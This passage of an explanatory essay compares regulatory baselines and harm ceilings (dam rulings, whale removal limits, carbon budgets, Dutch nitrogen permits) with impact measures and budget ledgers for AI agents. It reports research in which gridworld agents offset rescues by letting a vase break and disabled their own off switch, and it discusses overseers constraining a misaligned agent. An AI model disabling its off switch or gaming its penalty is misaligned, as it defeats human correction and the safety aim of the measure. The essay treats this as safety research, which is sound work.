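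In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how a baseline can move without anyone deciding to move it, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and to measure decline from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that as normal. Old records can correct for this, but they don't help if the rules require the reviewer to measure change from the present.

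### How past damage becomes "existing conditions"

Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that its actions are unlikely to jeopardize a protected species. In 2000 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that running the federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers as proposed would jeopardize eight species of salmon and steelhead trout. In 2004 it found no jeopardy, although it cited no improvement in the fish's condition.

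The Service had changed the comparison. Its new baseline included the dams, the damage they had already done, and any operations it considered compulsory, such as some flood control. It compared the proposed operations with a hypothetical case in which the same dams were run in the way best for the fish. It would consider the poor state the fish were already in only if the difference was appreciable.

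In *Nat'l Wildlife Federation v. State of Idaho* (2008), the Ninth Circuit rejected this method, saying it would let agencies destroy a species gradually as long as each step was modest enough, a "slow slide into oblivion" that the act was meant to prevent. The Service objected that counting old damage would block every federal action once a river was in bad enough condition. This worry is reasonable, because the latest applicant could be held responsible for decades of other people's decisions. The court replied that an action jeopardizes a species only if it causes some new harm. An agency can still act in a damaged river, but it has to judge the new harm by what the fish can tolerate in their present state.

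A similar dispute arose over the Coosa River, where the Alabama Power Company runs seven hydroelectric developments, the oldest from the 1920s. In 2013 FERC gave the company a new 30-year licence after finding no significant impact. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which advised on endangered species, acknowledged that the dams had changed the river forever and had probably helped to wipe out several species. But it wrote that these past impacts could not be considered in the relicensing. It predicted that the project might kill or harm every member of several protected mussel and snail species in particular stretches of the river, but concluded that this would not jeopardise the continued existence of those species.

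The government argued that the animals had lived in degraded conditions since at least 1964 and that the new licence would improve those conditions, for example by requiring a minimum flow in one stretch. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018), Judges Millett and Sentelle rejected this reasoning for the D.C. Circuit and cancelled the licence. They pointed out that the dams were still adding silt to the riverbed and altering the flow, so part of what the Service called history was a continuing effect of the project.

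FERC had long used existing conditions as its baseline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (2018). Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2018), described the D.C. Circuit's ruling as a break with earlier cases, including some of the court's own, that had accepted the practice.

There are practical reasons to use existing conditions as the baseline. A company can measure today's river, while records from before the dams may be poor. Refusing a licence also would not by itself bring back the old river. Comparing against existing conditions is the right way to find out what a decision will change, but not to judge how much more harm the river can take, because that depends on what it has already lost. The FAA made the same mistake with the flights over Zion.

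Measuring change from an untouched river causes different problems. Someone has to choose a date for the baseline, and the change attributed to the dams will include the effects of droughts and other people's farms.

### Three baselines for AI agents

AI researchers face the same choice when they design impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world. The aim is to discourage side effects that the designer did not think to forbid, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase that stands in its quickest route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in an impact measure is a reference point for measuring change rather than a standard for judging performance.

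*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) compares the world containing an AI with the world as it would be if nobody had managed to turn the AI on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why designers should not simply penalize distance from the initial state. An agent with that penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by others. The paper also mentions in passing that designers could give an agent a limited "budget" of impact, but it does not say how large the budget should be or who would keep track of it.

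Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested different baselines against each other. At each step, their agent receives

reward − β · d(s; s′)

where *s* is the state of the world after the action, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The table defines their three baselines and gives a rough equivalent for the Coosa River.

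| Baseline | State used for comparison | Rough equivalent on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The river before the first dam |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Today's river without the dams, but with everyone else's farms and towns |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Today's dammed river without the newly proposed change |

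The researchers also varied *d*. The simplest version, unreachability, measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability is finer:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers all *N* possible states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across these states compared with the baseline. A third measure, attainable utility, uses goals instead of states and is based on how much the agent's ability to achieve each goal has changed.

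### What each baseline made the agent do

Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one room, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.

With the starting-state baseline and either of the finer measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt. If the person had eaten it, the agent could no longer have reached a state in which that sushi existed, and would have been penalized for the person's action. With the other two baselines, the agent left the sushi alone.

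In another room, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent lifted off the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent was penalized for departing from the baseline for as long as the vase stayed intact. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for moving the vase applied only once, when the agent earned the reward, so the agent had no reason to put it back.

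Two versions with the inaction baseline that counted only irreversible losses also left the vase safe. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for the rescue and had nothing to offset. This is encouraging for an irreversibility budget, which also counts only permanent harm. However, in a further test, agents with the inaction baseline disabled their own off switch if the measure penalized only lost options. Staying switched on gave these agents more options, so the measure did not discourage disabling the switch.

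Careless tuning probably didn't cause the failures, because the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that worked best. But the rooms were tiny, and the agent had a perfect simulator of what would have happened if it had done nothing. The museum's agent would have to guess how many members would have left without its emails.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for judging safety. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives another example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a safe default as well as a null action.

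Offsetting can be desirable. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. They are more worried about an agent that reverses changes from long ago, because people may have come to rely on those changes. For example, draining a reservoir to restore the original valley would harm a town that has grown up beside it.

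### What the stepwise baseline forgets

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalize the same action more than once or penalize an agent for doing nothing. But this baseline has the same weakness as the existing-conditions rule. After an agent has drained 64% of the marsh, the baseline for its next action is the remaining 358 hectares. If it then drains 5% of that, the penalty covers only those 18 hectares, because the earlier damage is now part of the baseline.

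Delayed harm can go unpenalized in the same way. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the agent receives its penalty. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues address this by projecting two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first. This comparison catches the delayed effects of the latest action but leaves out damage from earlier ones.

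Adding up the stepwise penalties can recover the total. Suppose nothing in the world changes unless the agent acts, so that the stepwise baseline is simply the previous state. If *d* obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then

d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ≥ d(s₀, sₙ)

The sum is therefore at least as large as the total change. It is larger if the agent reverses a change, since opening and closing a door counts as two changes but leaves everything as it was. When the steps cause permanent losses of the same kind, such as hectares of marsh, no step reverses another and the sum equals the total change. The twenty permits add up to 642 hectares, which is also the difference between the marsh's original area and its final area.

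*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a distance closely related to the attainable utility penalty obeys this inequality. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 essay that proposes a method called attainable utility preservation, uses the inequality to show that dividing an action into smaller steps never reduces the total penalty. An agent that split a large transfer into thirty orders would therefore not lower its total penalty.

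The sum works only if every loss is measured in the same units. Percentages of what is left can't simply be added, because twenty successive losses of 5% would add up to 100% when the true loss is 64%. In the version of attainable utility preservation that Naiff and Goel describe, the penalty for each action is the change divided by what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing at that point. These penalties are also percentages of a quantity that changes, so someone who wants the total should add up the changes before dividing.

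If the world also changes by itself, the sum may no longer match the difference between the world with the agent and the world without it. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that avoids this problem by penalizing only the change in distance from the baseline since the previous step. Leaving aside a discount for later steps, and writing *d*ₙ for the distance after *n* steps, the penalties add up to

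(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₋₁) = dₙ − d₀

All the intermediate distances cancel, so only the final one matters. But with the inaction baseline, this gives the agent a reason to break the vase it rescued, because doing so reduces the final distance.

### From a penalty to a budget

A penalty that adds up correctly measures the total harm but does not necessarily limit it. If the reward for each step exceeds its penalty, the agent will take every step, just as a developer will keep buying permits that cost less than the land is worth.

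*Towards a New Impact Measure* turns the penalty into a limit by setting an impact budget, defined as a multiple of the effect of a tiny reference action such as making one paperclip. Because the agent's reward is bounded, any plan expected to exceed the budget scores worse than doing nothing.

The basic version of this budget did not limit the total penalty, because the agent made a new plan at every step and counted only future penalties. In the essay's example, the agent would never plan to press a penalized button more than five times. But if the presses kept failing to produce the reward, it would replan after each one and could keep pressing indefinitely. The remedy is to carry past penalties forward whenever a new plan involves doing anything, so that the agent in effect keeps a running total.

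The account still resets after a long fixed period, which the essay calls an epoch. The essay lists delaying an impact until the epoch ends as one way to evade the penalty. After a reset, the account also stops counting permanent damage that remains, as a rule that measures change from existing conditions does when a licence comes up for renewal.

### A series of low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a world in which nobody turned that AI on. This baseline stays fixed during the life of a single AI but shifts from one AI to the next, so the hundredth AI's baseline includes the effects of the previous ninety-nine. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if no single one does.

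The proposed solution is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Armstrong and Levinstein were not satisfied with it and called it a patch for one issue. They observed that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which does not mean the idea is safe.

Their doubt was justified. An AI that ignores the others will not plan around their work, but the harm still adds up.

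Another part of the paper uses a similar indifference to produce a large effect on purpose. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each supply one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. Each AI considers only the case where the other is switched off. The laser would then miss, so supplying the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact switched on, and together they deflect the asteroid. The researchers intended this as a way to get useful work out of cautious machines, but it also shows that a low-impact rating for each AI does not limit their combined impact. A penalty tied to one agent may also miss harm done by agents it delegates work to.

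A more recent method draws on attainable utility preservation to control agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent proposes. The overseers also score a cautious baseline action for the same situation, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The penalty for a proposed action *a* is

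Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i* and *a*₀ is the baseline action. After a bad outcome, the system gives the penalty more weight, and after a good one it gives it less. In a software test, weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss per action will not exceed a target set by the user in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. Because this guarantee covers only the average, an agent with a target of 1% could cause about 100 complete losses in 10,000 actions and 10,000 in a million. If the losses are permanent, the total keeps growing while the system meets its target, and each new action starts from a baseline that already includes them.

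## Setting a ceiling on total harm

A ceiling is a single limit on the total harm from all actions, rather than on the average loss per action. Once the total reaches the ceiling, nobody may cause more harm without new approval.

The right kind of ceiling depends on whether the damaged thing recovers. Young fish replace some of those that anglers catch, so a regulator can allow a similar catch every year. Nothing replaces a drained peat bog within a human lifetime, so a regulator who is willing to lose 100 hectares of bog can allow that loss only once. A rule that allows 100 hectares a year permits the same loss in the first year, but 1,000 hectares over ten years. An annual ceiling can last only if the recovery rate *r* in the equation for a stock of harm is above zero. The same condition applies to refilling an AI agent's budget every month.

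### Deaths that a whale population can bear

The U.S. Marine Mammal Protection Act sets an annual ceiling for each "stock", a population that managers treat as a unit. NMFS's *Final 2023 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2024), a notice from the National Marine Fisheries Service, gives the legal definition. The ceiling, or "potential biological removal", is the largest number of animals, leaving aside natural deaths, that people may remove while the stock can still reach or keep a healthy size. The formula is

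limit = N × ½R × F

where *N* is a minimum estimate of the population, *R* is the fastest rate at which it could grow, and *F* is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For 1,000 animals, a maximum growth rate of 4% and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10 deaths a year.

Each term allows for something that could go wrong. Surveys miss animals or count them twice, so *N* is a deliberately low estimate. A population grows at its maximum rate only when it is small and food is plentiful. In the simplest model, it grows at half that rate when it has filled half its habitat, so removing a fraction ½*R* of the population each year would hold it at about that size. The recovery factor leaves some of the growth for rebuilding the population.

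The limit is a share of the animals alive now, as each permit in the marsh example took 5% of the marsh that was left. That rule ruined the marsh but can work for whales, because whales breed. For something that can't grow, *R* is zero and the formula allows no removals.

The North Atlantic right whale shows how low the limit can go. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* puts the population at 384 at the start of 2024, with a 95% range of 375 to 394. With 375 animals, 4% growth and the lowest recovery factor, the formula gives a limit of 0.75 deaths a year, or three every four years. The sharp decline between 2015 and 2020 appears to have slowed, but people still kill more whales each year than recovery allows. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), ships and fishing gear are the leading causes of death, and only about 70 of the remaining females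 can bear young.

Exceeding the limit makes the stock "strategic", so the agency must review its status at least once a year. The agency may also draw up a plan to reduce accidental deaths in fishing, but exceeding the limit does not by itself close a fishery or slow ships. The plan for this species and two other large whales dates to 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Right Whale*. Thirty years later, deaths still exceed the limit. Yet Congress has barred the agency from adding right whale protections until 2029, and the government has withdrawn a proposal to change the speed rules for ships, as Pulitzer Center reports. In March 2026 the agency's parent body announced plans to roll back existing protections.

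The formula also lowers later limits too little after an excess. If people killed ten right whales in a year, the population would shrink by ten, which would lower the next year's limit by only 0.02. A limit that carried the excess forward would allow no deaths for about twelve years. Renewing the limit each year is reasonable when people usually stay within it, because a few extra deaths in one year matter little to a growing population. But it offers no protection when people exceed the limit every year.

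### The carbon budget

Carbon dioxide needs a one-time ceiling because the warming it causes depends on total emissions over time. Part of each tonne stays in the air for centuries or longer. As carbon dioxide builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps slightly less heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it. These effects roughly offset each other, so a tonne adds about the same warming whenever someone emits it. If emissions stopped, temperatures would stay roughly level instead of falling.

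Scientists can therefore turn a temperature limit into a quantity of carbon dioxide:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − further warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. It also estimated that the world could emit 500 billion more tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) estimates that this remaining budget was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026.

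Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* reports that people emitted 42.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, including 4.1 billion from changes in land use. At that rate the budget will last about three years. After that, people would have to emit nothing or remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Climate Change Tracker calculates that to stay within the budget, emissions would have to fall by 6 billion tonnes every year, reaching zero in about 2032 after another 127 billion tonnes.

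The budget has fallen by 370 billion tonnes in six years, although people emitted only about 250 billion. Revisions to the estimate must account for the other 120 billion or so. More revisions of this size are likely, because the calculation subtracts temperatures that are close together. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, an error of 0.1°C in the warming so far changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than the entire remaining budget. Other pollutants also affect temperature. Particles in dirty air cool the planet, and a decline in that cooling caused part of the recent warming.

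The budget also offers weak protection, since a world that kept exactly to it would still have an even chance of passing 1.5°C. In the IPCC's 2021 estimates, raising the chance of staying below 1.5°C to two in three reduced the budget from 500 to 400 billion tonnes, and raising it to five in six reduced the budget to 300 billion. The smallest budget would thus have allowed almost five fewer years of emissions, at the 2025 rate, than the largest. No authority can enforce any of these budgets by blocking the emissions that would exceed it.

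### A limit on added air pollution

Since 1977, the U.S. Clean Air Act has set enforceable ceilings on pollution in places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. An area's baseline is its pollution level when a company first applies to build a large new source there, and the total increase above that baseline may not exceed a fixed amount. For sulphur dioxide, the yearly average may rise by at most 20 micrograms per cubic metre in ordinary areas and 2 in the largest national parks.

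A company that wants to build a large plant has to show that the plant's emissions, added to the other increases since the baseline date, stay within the ceiling. The baseline does not move with each new permit. The air clears soon after a plant closes, and the plant's share of the ceiling becomes available again.

Congress set the 20-microgram limit by deciding how much deterioration to accept, not by finding the level at which damage begins. A firm that uses AI agents could likewise set a limit on the losses it will accept, even if it does not know how many mistaken emails would ruin its reputation.

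### The Dutch nitrogen programme

The Netherlands tried to cap added nitrogen pollution nationwide, hectare by hectare. Nitrogen compounds from manure, traffic and industry settle on protected heaths and bogs, where they acidify the soil and overload it with nutrients. Each habitat has a "critical deposition value", the yearly amount of nitrogen above which it risks damage. Many protected sites already received far more than this, which made it hard to approve new farms, roads and houses nearby.

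In July 2015 the government began the Programma Aanpak Stikstof, a six-year programme to restore these habitats while making room for new projects. *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), the ruling that ended the programme, describes it in detail. The Raad van State (Council of State), which issued the ruling, is both the country's highest general administrative court and an adviser to the government. The programme's rules depended on how many moles of nitrogen, at 14 grams each, a project added to a protected site.

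| Nitrogen added per hectare per year | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 moles | No permit |
| 0.05 to 1 mole | No permit, but some projects had to notify the authorities |
| Over 1 mole | A permit, with a share of the "development space" for any increase |

Development space was part of a larger total called deposition space, the amount of nitrogen that new activities could add. The government created this space from reductions it expected. It calculated that new rules for barns, manure and animal feed would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotons a year by 2020. As a safety margin, it counted on only 6.4 kilotons and released half of the resulting fall in deposition as development space. It also used part of a decline it expected to happen anyway.

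The programme had several features of a well-designed budget. It reserved space for projects too small to need a permit. The exemption limit for a site dropped from 1 mole to 0.05 moles if 5% or less of that reserve was left for any hectare of vulnerable habitat there. Authorities could allocate no more than 60% of the unreserved development space in the first three years. A computer system recorded what they allocated, and yearly reports were to show whether the plan was on course.

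A conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged the permits of six farms near two peat bogs in the south. One permit was for a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add as much as 2.99 moles per hectare a year to one of the bogs. The Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the programme complied with the Habitats Directive.

The EU judges answered in November 2018. They did not object in principle to approving projects through a programme, and thought a joint assessment was better suited to examining cumulative effects. But the joint assessment had to meet the same standard as an assessment of a single project. The government could count the expected benefits of its measures only if those benefits were certain at the time of the assessment.

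On 29 May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the programme failed this test. The government had not yet carried out some of the restoration work, and some emission rules were not yet in force. Nobody could predict the deposition in each small map cell with enough certainty. Authorities could also allocate deposition space before deposition had fallen. They could therefore no longer use the programme's assessment to justify permits, and the exemptions for small deposits had no valid basis either.

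Two weeks later, Ministerie van LNV's *Brief van de minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2019) told parliament that the ruling had serious and immediate consequences for businesses and for plans for housing, infrastructure and flood protection. Businesses that had relied on the exemption now lacked a permit they needed. In February 2026, an appeal court held that the state had acted unlawfully towards these businesses and could owe them damages, according to a motion in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

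### Spending room before it exists

The main fault was timing. In this invented example, a hectare receives 1,600 moles of nitrogen a year. The government plans measures that should remove 100 moles, cautiously counts on 50, and allots 25 of those to new projects. Following the Dutch rule, it hands out 60% of the 25 in the first three years.

| | After 3 years | After 6 years, if the measures remove 50 | After 6 years, if they remove only 20 |
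|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the measures | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Added by new projects | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Total deposition | 1,605 | 1,575 | 1,605 |

After three years the hectare is worse off than at the start, even though the government was cautious and the measures may still succeed. If the measures fall short, the extra nitrogen remains, because Dutch authorities generally granted development space with no end date. The programme let them grant less space later, but that would not have removed farms already operating.

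Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Stikstofaanpak draagt onvoldoende bij om de wettelijke doelen te halen*, which reports the findings of three Dutch research institutes, describes a standstill in national deposition from 2010 to 2017, followed by a further decline. Authorities were therefore allocating deposition room in the programme's first years while the national total was hardly falling.

The government could have waited to release room until it had measured a fall. In the example, it would have had 5 moles to give away after three years instead of 15. If the measures worked, it could still have given away all 25 by the end of the sixth year. Builders and farmers would have had to wait, but would not have lost permits they had already used.

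Waiting would not have solved a second problem, which was that the sites were already above their critical values and the directive required the Netherlands to protect them whether or not anyone wanted to build. Under the EU ruling, the government could not offset the harm from new projects with measures it had to take anyway to protect nature. Some or all of the 50 moles would therefore have gone towards reducing the existing excess. A regulator has room to allow new harm only when the total is below the ceiling, or when someone makes an additional reduction specifically to offset a new project.

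### The dispute over a new lower limit

Since the ruling, the argument has moved to how small a deposit must be for officials to ignore it. Backes and Petersen (2026) explain in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* that the official calculator rounds to the nearest hundredth of a mole, so anything below 0.005 moles per hectare a year counts as zero. The government wants to raise this threshold to 1 mole, 200 times the current level.

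Rijksoverheid's *Rekenkundige ondergrens voor juridische toets naar Raad van State* (2025) gives the government's reasons for the change. Scientists can't determine accurately where such small amounts land, and the government considers it unjust to hold a business responsible for them. In work the government requested, Petersen had concluded that nobody can reliably measure a deposit below 1 mole or link it to a particular source. Instruments can detect about 10 moles, and Petersen set the limit at a tenth of that.

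In its advice to the government, the Council of State called the proposal vulnerable, because a deposit that instruments can't detect still exists and a model can still estimate it (Raad van State, 2025). Ignoring small deposits always makes the total too low. An earlier expert committee had accepted that calculations at 0.005 moles were highly uncertain, but wanted to keep the limit so that many small emissions could not add up to a large increase. The Council also warned that judges might treat the new limit as a policy exemption, which would be lawful only if the government had first assessed the total deposition from all the exempt projects, as the 2018 and 2019 rulings required.

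Petersen's argument is strongest for a single project, since it is hard to blame a farm for an effect that nobody can trace to it. It is much weaker for the total, because if 100 projects each add 0.9 moles to the same hectare, they add 90 moles, about nine times the smallest amount instruments can detect. A lower limit alone would also be a step back from the 2015 programme, which at least reserved space for small deposits and tightened the exemption when that space ran low.

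Supporters of the higher limit dispute the legal risk. EIB's *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025), a note from a research institute for the construction industry, calls the Council of State's reasoning inconsistent. Boomsma (2026), in *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s*, told parliament that scientists broadly agree that model results below 0.5 moles should be disregarded. Supporters can also point to a 2023 judgment in which the Council of State let officials ignore deposits more than 25 kilometres from their source. In its advice, the Council of State says that long-distance uncertainties are of a different kind, and that scientists do not fully agree about the 1-mole limit.

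By June 2026 the government had accepted much of the criticism. In Ministerie van LVVN's *Weer ruimte voor boer, natuur en bouw* (2026), agriculture minister Jaimi van Essen wrote that deposits below the new limit add up, and that responsibility for them would move from businesses to the state. The limit would therefore need extra measures to prevent local increases. If those measures were not secure by the end of 2027, the government would turn to separate thresholds for each area.

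In November the government brought the planned start forward to 1 July 2027. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the new date depends on final emission targets and formal rules against regional increases. ANP's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that Van Essen also wants to prevent authorities from approving many small projects one after another. Such a rule could cap the exempt total if it sets a numerical limit for each site and someone keeps count. Legal experts mentioned in the same report fear that a court will strike down the higher limit anyway, while Van Essen expects the conditions to remove the legal risk.

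The government also proposes to change what the ceiling measures, replacing the legal targets tied to critical deposition values with emission targets for each sector. Farming would have to cut its ammonia emissions by 42–46% between 2019 and 2035. Farmers have more control over their emissions than over how much nitrogen lands on a particular site, but the damage depends on where it lands. The ministry itself estimates that a cut in the zones around vulnerable sites is 2.5 to 3 times as effective as one elsewhere. Blik op Nieuws' *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* reports a forecast by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, that the farming target is within reach if major reforms succeed. Even if the target is met, more than half the area of the sensitive sites would still exceed its critical value in 2035, and so remain at risk of damage.

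### Safety margins when the danger level is unknown

A regulator who doesn't know how much harm is safe can set the ceiling below the best estimate. The whale formula shows the downside of doing so. The table assumes a population of 1,000 animals, far fewer than its habitat can support. People kill exactly as many as the limit allows, and the regulator believes the population's maximum growth rate is 4%.

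| Recovery factor | Deaths allowed in the first year | Yearly change if the rate is 4% | Yearly change if it is really 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +2% | −1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | +3% | None |
| 0.1 | 2 | +3.8% | +0.8% |

If the regulator is right about the growth rate, even a factor of 1 lets the population double in about 35 years. A factor of 0.1 shortens this to about 19 years, but fishing crews must prevent 18 more deaths in the first year, perhaps by buying different gear or staying out of some waters. If the regulator is wrong and the rate is only 1%, the population slowly dies out with a factor of 1 but can still recover with a factor of 0.1. The best margin depends on how uncertain the growth rate is and how bad it would be to lose the whales.

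A margin must also cover the right kind of error. The Dutch government counted on less than half of the emission cuts it had calculated. This margin protected well against cuts that were smaller than calculated, but much less against cuts that came late or reduced deposition in the wrong place.

The case for starting with a low limit is strongest for a one-time ceiling, which caps total harm rather than harm per year. A government willing to lose 100 hectares of bog can allow the loss of only 70 at first, then decide whether to allow the other 30 after scientists learn more. With an annual fishing limit, crews can't go back and catch the fish they gave up last year if the limit turns out to have been stricter than necessary.

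## Keeping one account across many AI agents

A limit on harm from AI agents works only if something keeps a running total while they act. The museum's two agents were deleting different records, and neither had any reason to know how much the other had destroyed. In March 2026, Sahoo proposed a shared total for such cases as part of a framework for keeping military AI agents under human control.

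### Scores and a collective limit

In this scheme every tool call has a score ι between 0 and 1 for how far its consequences are beyond undoing. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an order to release a weapon scores 1. After *t* calls, an agent's total is

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

The commander sets a budget for the mission. When the agent's total reaches the budget, the agent must pause and ask a person for authorisation to continue. It must also show the calls it plans to make and what its total would be after them, so that the commander can step in before the total reaches the budget.

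A group of agents has a second budget that limits the sum of its members' totals. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5.0, and the group has a budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the group can reach its limit before any drone reaches its own. If all eight drones use their budgets at the same rate, they must stop when each has used about 3.1. One drone can still use its full 5.0 if the others use less.

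The rule can let the total exceed the budget, because an agent pauses only after the total has reached it. If the group's total is 24.9 and all eight drones take a maximum-score action at once, it rises to 32.9.

The numbers also conflict with another part of the framework. Sahoo rates human control by the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the budget that remains, and limits agents to reversible actions when that rating falls below 0.6. A drone would face this restriction after using little more than 2.0 of its 5.0. Eight drones would therefore be restricted after using about 16 in total, so the collective limit of 25 would rarely matter. In the example mission, 71% of the budget remains after 33 minutes, yet the overall rating is 0.86 twelve minutes later. This is possible only if the commander has topped up the budget, which Sahoo does not mention in describing the mission.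 A designer could fix these faults in an invented scenario, but they suggest that nobody has yet run the scheme.

### Reserving room before acting

A later design closes the gap by checking the total before each action. Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, describe it in *The Irreversibility Budget*. It borrows a method that databases use to stop two customers from buying the last item in stock:

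1. An agent proposes an action, such as placing an order with a supplier.
2. A trusted program outside the agent identifies the type of action and sets the charge, which is a cautious estimate of the residual loss. The agent supplies neither.
3. The program checks three ledgers together: the agent's, that of the workflow the agent is part of, and that of the tenant, meaning the company or customer that owns them.
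4. If all three have room, the program reserves the charge in each. If any one lacks room, it denies the action or refers it to someone with the authority to approve it.
5. Once the action has gone through, the program confirms the reservation and the charge becomes permanent. If the agent drops the action, the program cancels the reservation and frees the room.

An action with charge *c* may therefore proceed only if, for every ledger ℓ on the path from agent to tenant,

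reserved(ℓ) + committed(ℓ) + c ≤ B(ℓ)

where *B* is the budget, "reserved" is the sum of charges for pending actions and "committed" is the sum for completed ones. The table applies the rule to an invented order with a charge of $20,000.

| Ledger | Budget | Committed | Reserved | Total with this order | Room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Workflow | $120,000 | $70,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 | Yes |
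| Tenant | $250,000 | $200,000 | $35,000 | $255,000 | No |

The program denies the order even though the agent has used only a quarter of its own budget. Without the "reserved" column, the tenant would appear to have room for the order, and its ledger would exceed the limit once the pending orders went through.

The program also has to check and reserve in one indivisible step. Suppose $20,000 is left and two agents each propose an order with a charge of $15,000. If both check the balance before either reserves, both orders go through and overdraw the budget by $10,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this error with agents that shared a budget for AI model fees. When the agents could check the balance at the same time, they overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that prevented simultaneous checks, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each.

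Sometimes a program gets no confirmation of whether an action went through, for example because the connection failed before the supplier replied. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under limits on computing resources, releases a reservation only if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reserved amount as used. The design must also handle accounting failures that happen after an action has taken effect, since correcting the ledger will not undo the action.

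An amount can also grow after the check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. A manager must review any account with more than $250,000 of past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but nobody repeats the check, and the insurer issues an automatic quote. A purchasing agent would have the same problem if it reserved budget for the quoted price and the invoice was higher.

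The usual remedy is to reserve the most budget an action could use, then release whatever it didn't use. This is safe, but it ties up budget that other agents could have used. With its default settings, Khan's software reserved four to six times what the calls actually cost.

### What the ledger guarantees

The ledger in *The Irreversibility Budget* must never let charges exceed a budget, must count a confirmation once even if it arrives twice, must preserve its record through a crash, and must also include each agent's charges in the totals for that agent's workflow and tenant.

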